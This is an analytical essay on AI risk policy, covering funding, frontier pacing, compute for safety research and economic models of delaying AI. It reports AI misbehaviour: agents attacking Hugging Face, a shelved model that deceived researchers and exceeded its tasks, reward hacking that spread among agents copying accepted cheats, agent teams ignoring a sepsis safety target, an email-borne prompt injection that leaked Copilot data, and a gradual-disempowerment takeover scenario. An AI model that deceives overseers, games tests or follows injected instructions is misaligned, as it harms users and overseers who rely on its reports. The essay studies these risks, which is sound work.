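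If fear of extinction were diverting legislators, we would expect something closer to the reverse. Broad rules against discrimination by algorithms did almost disappear from the agenda, and Colorado greatly weakened the law it had passed in 2024. But federal pressure explains this better than talk of extinction. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws, but named child safety and data centres as areas to leave alone. States then passed many laws on those two subjects. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have influenced their choices, though both subjects would have drawn attention anyway.

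Most state legislatures had finished for the year before Coxon resigned, so their laws are not evidence of how his warning affected their priorities. Members of Congress have begun to talk more about catastrophe. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counts 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram checked the Senate results more thoroughly than the House ones. The count shows how far the concern has spread, but a senator can make such a statement quickly and still spend most of the week on other issues, such as electricity prices.

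### Where the money goes

AlgorithmWatch has a stronger case on funding. Its paper reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. The foundation is now called Coefficient Giving, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in late summer that it had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes. According to The Next Web, Coefficient describes the rise in its AI funding as a one-off surge.

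Funders concerned with present harms have less to spend. According to the MacArthur Foundation, ten American foundations have pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme that covers work, democracy, education and the arts. That averages $100 million a year. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists many awards of $500,000. Coefficient gave $36 million to a single AI safety group, Redwood Research, nearly twice the total for that round of grants.

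The imbalance is real, but it doesn't show that money moved away from present harms. That depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Coefficient's other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so if its founders had never heard of AI risk, they might well have funded more malaria treatment rather than research on biased algorithms. Humanity AI's half-billion is new money, pledged when extinction risk from AI was already a prominent subject.

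Causes do compete for money within a funder's budget. When Smith asked why Coefficient does not spend more on protecting American democracy, Berger answered that the cause is "not as neglected" as others. He meant that an extra dollar does more good where fewer people already give. AlgorithmWatch could reply that a cause with many donors may still need far more than it receives.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

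Philosophers have examined the charge too. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it helps companies turn public discussion towards the future;
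- it leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.

A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find no evidence of a causal link between investment and worry about extinction. ChatGPT's success explains both, much as Anthropic's sales explained its funding more simply than Marcus did. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies dominated debates about their own products, usually by playing down the dangers. Executives therefore owe their influence to wealth and position, and would have it without any talk of extinction. This is persuasive about executives but does not answer Ball, who complains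 that journalists treat skill at building AI as skill at predicting its effects on the world.

Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies were steering discussion towards future risks. That finding is less convincing now, since three of the industry's best-known chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. But the paper's warning that steering discussion this way would be risky for companies looks sound, because frightened politicians may regulate more. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that talk of future risks could cause some distraction if it were abstract and openly played down current harms.

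Their evidence on lawmakers comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Babwah Brennen reports that a year later California and New York both enacted safety laws for frontier models, as well as the country's first laws on companion chatbots. Legislation on both subjects advanced together in those states, though two states are a small sample.

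Swoboda and colleagues think the remaining premise fails because attention isn't fixed, and interest in one AI risk can lead people to others. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a laboratory worried about bias might spend its time removing prejudiced text from its training data, which may do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. Overall, they judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported". Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers may want to check the reasoning with that in mind. Most of the reasoning holds up well against the later evidence from state laws.

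Mollick and AlgorithmWatch could still be right about priorities even if concern about extinction isn't what distracts legislators from present harms. If legislators spend too little time on AI's effects on schools, they should spend more, whatever the reason for the neglect.

### Shared remedies and real conflicts

Some measures help with both kinds of harm. The California and New York laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to regulators, and the Illinois bill adds yearly audits by outside firms. Regulators could use the same powers to learn about both an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers and one that discriminates against the hospital's patients. But if the definition of "critical" covers only mass casualties or loss of control, a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm herself will not appear in the reports. California legislators have also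 considered making companion-chatbot companies assess risks before release, which would apply a method from frontier safety to an everyday product.

Holding companies legally responsible for what their agents do would suit both camps too. It would answer Ball's complaint about blame and give OpenAI a financial reason to watch its agents more closely.

Reducing present harms may also lower existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing systems can make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe one such path, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, and the weakened democracies then fail to cooperate against larger threats. This path is plausible, but advocates could make the same argument for almost any good cause, and nobody has measured how much a given reform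 would reduce existential risk.

AlgorithmWatch thinks cooperation between the camps breaks down when one of them multiplies a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because no present injustice can outweigh the result. This is a fair objection to someone who relies on a tiny probability and a vast future, but it is weaker against Hubinger, whose estimate would imply hundreds of millions of expected deaths among people already alive.

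The sharpest conflict may come in Congress. Babwah Brennen warns that a federal law on frontier models could disrupt recent state legislation, especially if it stopped states from making their own rules. Legislators might then trade state laws on chatbots and insurers for national protection against catastrophe. Someone who fears extinction above all might accept that trade, but Mollick or AlgorithmWatch would have good reason to refuse it. Congress could avoid the choice by setting a national standard for frontier models and leaving the states' other AI laws in force.

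## The view that rapid deployment raises the stakes

AlgorithmWatch and Mollick want more attention paid to the AI that people already use. Some people who fear a future catastrophe also pay close attention to present use, because they think rapid deployment could make a disaster more likely or more harmful. In their view, growth amplifies a danger that has some other source.

The claim that rapid deployment multiplies the risk of catastrophe can't establish that the risk exists. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and decides that rapid deployment triples it should move to 3%, but they still need a separate reason to think 1% was the right starting point.

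Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known statement of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published days after Coxon resigned. He asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He does not want them to stop, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he says progress has sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also alarmed him.

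Amodei grants that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned and more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a bold forecast to base on one incident, though anyone can check it by September 2027.

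His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei's argument is mainly about capability, but growth could increase the danger in at least five ways, some supported by much better evidence than others.

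### Dependence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, people can change a technology cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. For example, when evidence emerged that leaded petrol harmed children's brains, carmakers had already designed engines that needed high-octane fuel, and oil companies had built refineries to supply it.

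A hospital that starts using AI to read scans can go back to its radiologists the next day. Ten years later, it may have stopped training radiologists, and it may plan its budget and waiting lists on the assumption that AI reads every scan in seconds. If someone then finds a serious fault in the system, switching it off will harm patients too.

The Collingridge dilemma partly answers the legislator who votes against every AI safety bill until somebody finds a remedy that works, because by then the remedy may cost far more. But it also implies that early rules will often be wrong, which is what she fears. This is a reason to prefer measures that keep deployment reversible, such as requiring the hospital to keep enough people who can read a scan.

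*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the concern about dependence much further, describing a path to existential catastrophe that requires neither a sudden AI takeover nor a terrorist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems can't run without human work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%.

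If AI does most work better and more cheaply, this second protection disappears. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Workers lose their wages, so they have less to spend and gain nothing by going on strike. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. The richest companies use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes voters less able to stop the process. In the worst case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the world is rich by economic measures. Economic growth could hide the change for years.

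Kulveit and colleagues support this mainly by reasoning about incentives. The labour share they cite has stayed near 60% through more than a century of automation, so there is no historical example of the process they fear. They answer that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. Employment studies so far, including the Danish one, do not show this happening.

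*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their power. That assumption needs a defence, because a society with impoverished consumers and failing institutions might not keep paying for better AI. Norway is also a partial counterexample to the claim about governments. It has an enormous oil income and has remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs its people to staff the police, the army and the oil rigs. Neither side can point to a state that needed almost none of its people, so the argument works better as a reason to protect institutions early than as a forecast.

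### Competition

Suppose two companies each test a new model for eight weeks. If one cuts testing to six weeks, it reaches customers two weeks earlier. If the other then does the same, neither is ahead, but both now sell models with two weeks' less testing. This can happen repeatedly even if neither company is reckless.

The pressure is greatest when companies release models in quick succession. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two further models later that month, and it had another ready for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A company can lose its lead at that pace if it spends an extra month on testing. Industry insiders told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving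 testers days to examine some models, while a person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, which may be true, since software can now run many of them.

The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's decision not to release its October model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September and gave safety as the reason. Gangwar, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, writes that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the company gave up something valuable by withholding it.

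This shows that a company in the middle of a race can act on a bad test result. It is less clear how much it shows about how strong competition usually is. OpenAI made the decision three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when a scandal would have been unusually damaging. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the company lost only weeks. OpenAI also set the passing standard itself, and outsiders can't tell how many earlier models barely met it.

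Safety measures can cost money even when no release is at stake. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and introduced new monitoring. "Compute" means computing power, and an overhead of 20% means that work that needed 100 chips now needs 120. If the overhead applied to everything OpenAI did, the same chips would do about 83% as much work. Anthropic saw no need to pause. A company that bears such a cost alone falls behind, which is a good argument for making every company bear it.

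Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also improve safety. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions, which he considers far too weak.

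The same essay gives a rough idea of how much caution a company will adopt alone. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

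In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds a delay of 14 days for each generation of models almost absurd. He calculates that if six more generations lead to an AI that nobody can stop, the delays would give humanity 84 more days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do. But if a rival would reach the same point anyway, one company's delay may add little time, which is why Amodei wants a law.

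In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's account of commercial incentives but takes it as a reason to question whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November partly meet Karpf's objection, since a government agency could enforce them against Anthropic too.

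### Revenue and the two budgets

More customers bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train more capable models, and those models attract more customers. The same revenue funds safety research, but companies have less commercial incentive to spend it there. Customers will pay for a model that follows their instructions, but much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who aren't customers.

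Anthropic provides the best current figures, but they are far from complete. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how the company divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

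The dollar value of that share depends on how much of the $10 billion went to research and how much to serving customers. The table is based on the assumption that research took between one-third and two-thirds of the total.

| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | nearly $10bn | Josh You |
| Research and development | $3.3–6.7bn | Assumed share |
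| Safety's part of that | $0.2–0.4bn | 6%, from EconoTimes |
| All other research and development | $3.1–6.3bn | The remainder |

On these figures, other research gets about 16 times as much compute as safety research. Both dollar amounts could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The 6% is Anthropic's estimate of its own work in a single week, and the company decided what counted as safety. Some of the other research may not make models more capable. The figures also leave out salaries, which matter because a safety researcher may need far fewer chips than a team training a large model. Still, the field also appears small by headcount. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in March that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

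If Anthropic's spending quadruples and safety research keeps its 6% share, the safety budget quadruples too. Growth makes matters worse only if that share falls or if safety research benefits less from extra money than other work does. No company has published several years of figures that would show whether the share is falling. The second possibility is quite plausible, because some questions take time to answer. A company can't find out how an agent behaves over six months of work by running six agents for a month each.

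Defenders of growth can fairly argue that revenue funds the advanced models safety researchers need to study. Amodei similarly thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

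Extra safety research need not come at the expense of capability research, either. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that can take computing power for safety research from its customers. Moving customers' compute to safety work, mostly early on, lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested, cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. The percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows, but the model does show that a laboratory can expand its safety budget without delaying any new capability.

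A law could set minimum shares, but someone would have to check that companies met them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and publish the totals. In their example, a slowdown cuts capability research's share of computing from 66% to 20%. They warn that companies would have strong reasons to cheat, and that auditors would need more than the basic logs to catch them. Someone would also have to decide what counts as capability research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better can make it safer and more useful.

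### Many agents at once

As companies deploy more agents, the agents increasingly work in groups and build on each other's output. Two studies from November 2026 found that groups can behave much worse than their members do alone.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. "Reward hacking" means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with several automatic tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade them to write code that produced the answer the faulty test required.

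Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, but a single accepted cheat also raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

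The agents might have copied the cheat because its acceptance looked like permission, or because it showed them a method that worked. Vaid's experiments suggest that both played a part. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied it despite having good reason to think it was forbidden.

Cheating also spread without any sign of approval. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheating agent in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

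The more agents there are, the more likely it is that one will cheat first. When Vaid gave teams of 256 an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, or about 1.3%. If 256 agents each have an independent 1.3% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.987²⁵⁶, or about 96%. A fault that looks negligible in a test of one agent can therefore be almost certain to appear in a large group, where other agents can copy it.

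The experiments have clear limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test. The habit of cheating was also less durable than it appears from the headline figures. When the same conversation moved on to another problem, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat go through cheated again, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But the figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem.

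Agents may also fail as a group because each leaves a problem to the others, as bystanders at an accident sometimes do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this diffusion of responsibility by asking Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

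In one version, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager agent divided it among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice the harm, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

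On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so the results don't show that better models make worse teams. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results less well on that task, and all the models came from one company. In practice, a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent.

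The table compares the remedies in the two studies.

| Remedy | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI reviewer rejects cheats | Vaid | It approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of agents who saw a cheat still cheated |
| An honest agent posts a warning | Vaid | Cheats fell from 61 in 80 to 12, and to 2 after a second warning |
| The same kind of warning after the system has accepted a cheat | Vaid | 82% still cheated |
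| Agents review each other's work | Srinivasan and colleagues | No reliable improvement |
| Agents share a group chat | Srinivasan and colleagues | Partial improvement in two models on the sepsis task |
| One agent leads on safety | Srinivasan and colleagues | Helped often, but unevenly |
| A safety lead and a written safety document | Srinivasan and colleagues | The most reliable remedy on both programming tasks |

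The safety lead could change any file in the project, whichever agent had written it. The document the manager wrote before dividing up the work seems to have helped differently, by making each programmer more cautious. Both remedies take little effort, so this mechanism is the easiest to address with engineering. But developers have to know they need them, and catching a bad result at the end was not enough in either study.

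### Access

An agent that can only write text can give bad advice. If its user also lets it send email, move money and change files, it can act on its mistakes. People have good reason to grant these permissions, since an agent that must ask before every step saves them little time. OpenAI's incidents showed that agents may also use access that nobody meant to give them.

The permissions given to AI agents also help attackers. A language model reads its user's instructions and the text of a web page or email in the same way, so an attacker can hide instructions in the text that the agent may follow. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's private data, even if nobody clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

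The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that this sort of theft requires an agent that can read private data, read text from strangers, and send information out. Removing any one of these permissions blocks the theft. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give an AI system only the access it needs, which companies can do without first solving alignment.

Limiting AI agents' access is difficult because useful jobs often require them to read what strangers write, look up private information and send messages. An agent that answers customers' emails has to do all three. Limits on access can also conflict with other safety measures. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the agent acting as safety lead was effective partly because it had permission to change everything, but an attacker who took control of it would have the same permission.

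### When gradual release makes AI safer

The strongest general reply to these arguments is that society learns about AI by using it, so holding it back could be more dangerous. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual introduction gives people and institutions time to understand each advance and adapt. If companies kept their models secret for ten years, the first AI agents the public encountered would already be extremely capable. It is better to discover that agents break into websites while they are doing a task as minor as looking for hospital statistics.

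The Hugging Face attack supports both this reply and Amodei's argument. The agents did little damage, and within months OpenAI tightened its security, Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators in, and the head of a leading AI company changed his mind about the pace of development. A secret programme might have produced the same agents with nobody outside it to press for changes.

The reply works only if people can see a fault, undo the harm and correct the cause before the next model arrives. The Copilot flaw met all three conditions, because researchers found it and Microsoft could change the product for every customer at once. A company can withdraw a model in an afternoon if it runs the model on its own computers, but not once people have downloaded it. A hospital that no longer trains radiologists can't quickly stop depending on AI either.

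Some faults are hard to detect. Tests of single agents would have missed most of what Vaid found. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence while incomes rise, so many would mistake the early stages for success.

Gradual release calls for small steps with enough time between them to find and fix faults, and a company that releases models very quickly may take small steps without leaving enough time. If it needs 12 weeks to find and fix a fault but releases a new model every six weeks, two more models may go out with the same fault. OpenAI learned in August or September about three incidents that had happened in June. Anthropic's 14-day wait would have ended before anyone discovered them, while a 90-day wait would have covered most or all of the delay.

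## Weighing present benefits against a chance of catastrophe

A 90-day wait gives developers time to find faults, but it also delays the next model's benefits. If that model would have helped doctors treat a disease, some people who could have lived will die during the wait. The case for slowing AI companies down therefore depends on how much good AI does and how much safer a delay would make people.

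### Measured benefits and promised ones

The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which give the AI to a randomly chosen group. Three trials of AI tutors reported conflicting results in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress, and would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained most.

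In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. AI tutoring can evidently work very well or do harm, and much probably depends on how teachers and students use it.

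Medicine has at least one firmer result. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly divided about 106,000 women attending breast screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other, an AI program rated each scan first, and usually only the most suspicious ones went to a second radiologist. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, against 262 in the other group, and did 44% less reading. Over the next two years, slightly fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, though that difference may be chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

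The Swedish program only reads mammograms, so a limit on the next frontier model would leave it in use. Every AI tutor in the three school and university trials would also stay in use. Slowing frontier development would mostly delay benefits that nobody has measured yet, such as the cures for major diseases that Amodei hopes for.

### A break-even calculation for people now alive

Suppose that hope is partly right. About 60 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion. If more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a year's delay postpones this by a year, the delay costs 6 million lives. Extinction would cost 8.2 billion. The delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of extinction by

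6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10% would support the delay if it cut the risk to about 9.93% or lower, a reduction of roughly one part in 140. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would need the delay to remove nearly three-quarters of it, and below 0.07% no delay could be worthwhile.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lives lost to a year's delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
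|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| AI would prevent 1% of deaths | 0.6 million | 0.007 points |
| AI would prevent all deaths | 60 million | 0.7 points |
| A tenth, but existing models would deliver three-quarters of the benefit anyway | 1.5 million | 0.02 points |
| A tenth, but each person saved gains 10 years and each victim of extinction loses 40 | 6 million | 0.02 points |
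| A tenth, and one future generation of 8.2 billion also counts | 6 million | 0.04 points |

A tenth is a generous guess, because new drugs have to go through clinical trials and many people die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat. The fourth row matters because "slowing AI" can mean very different things. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes would leave every existing product on sale, and hospitals could keep finding better uses for them.

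By this calculation, a delay is harder to justify if rivals may ignore it. To be worthwhile, a delay with only a one-in-ten chance of working must cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points when it does work.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

AI might make people much richer as well as save lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. He then works out how long people should keep using it.

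The answer depends on a utility function, a formula for how much wellbeing a person gets from consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here *c* is consumption per person, with today's American average set at 1. Death counts as zero, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than death. The important term is *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When *γ* is above 1, wellbeing can't rise past a fixed limit, however much consumption grows.

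Jones sets the constants so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with the values American policymakers use. With *γ* at 2, the average American's wellbeing is 6 today and can't exceed 7. Infinite wealth would raise that wellbeing by only a sixth, so she should not take a large risk of losing what she has.

People should use the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that ratio is 10. If *γ* is 1, a year of life isn't worth that much until people are 55 times richer, so they would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. With the same growth and a 2% yearly risk, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth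 more than that, so the average American should switch the AI off at once.

Many poorer people might disagree with her. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, so he would keep running the AI at a 2% yearly risk.

In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking.

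| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and death rates halve | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth barely changes how much risk is worth accepting, because extra money runs into the ceiling on wellbeing. Longer lives avoid that ceiling and change the acceptable risk far more. Jones assumes that AI might cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After he discounts the later years, the longer life is worth a third more than the shorter one. A person who wants to maximise expected value should therefore accept up to a 25% chance of dying now to get it, since a 75% chance of the longer life is worth as much as the shorter life for certain.

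For someone with *γ* at 2, the promise of 200-year lives from medical advances raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%, so the result depends heavily on whether that promise holds. The comparison is also between using the AI now and never using it. If safety research could deliver the same 200-year lives later at a 5% risk, accepting 29% today would usually be foolish. Jones grants that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to allow a pause. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

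### How much to spend on safety

Suppose instead that AI will arrive whatever anyone decides. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

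In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction in ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of the simulations the best choice was to spend nothing. These calculations don't include benefits to future generations.

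These figures are hard to reconcile with his own inputs. Spending 15.8% of the $56,000 that an average American consumes each year would total about $88,000 over ten years, but lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with the value of one year's lost consumption. If that is corrected and his other assumptions are kept, the first dollar is worth spending only if the starting risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 10%, the right amount to spend would be about 16% of GDP a year.

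The case for spending more does not depend on such large sums, though. Suppose $30 billion, about 0.1% of American GDP, could reduce a 1% risk to 0.99%. That would save 34,000 American lives on average, worth $340 billion. Jones's example assumes that the same money would do much less, but nobody knows how effective it would be. Safety research is a very small field, so each of the next few billion dollars spent on it may achieve far more than the average dollar in a programme that consumed a sixth of the economy.

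In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They similarly argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use would justify spending much more on prevention, without appealing to the far future.

### Waiting to learn

A delay can also help by giving people time to find out whether the technology is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this in a model of an economy with many sectors, where each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors will be unable to switch back, just as a school system might be stuck with chatbots after finding that they harm learning.

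In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, a new technology carries a 20% chance of disaster. If the disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors then using the technology can't switch back. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once its gain from the new technology exceeds its expected loss, so the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%.

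If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology spreads more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they assume that damage grows with capability, so such a technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefit lies far ahead. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's own output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. In either case, private firms would adopt too quickly if they ignored harm to others.

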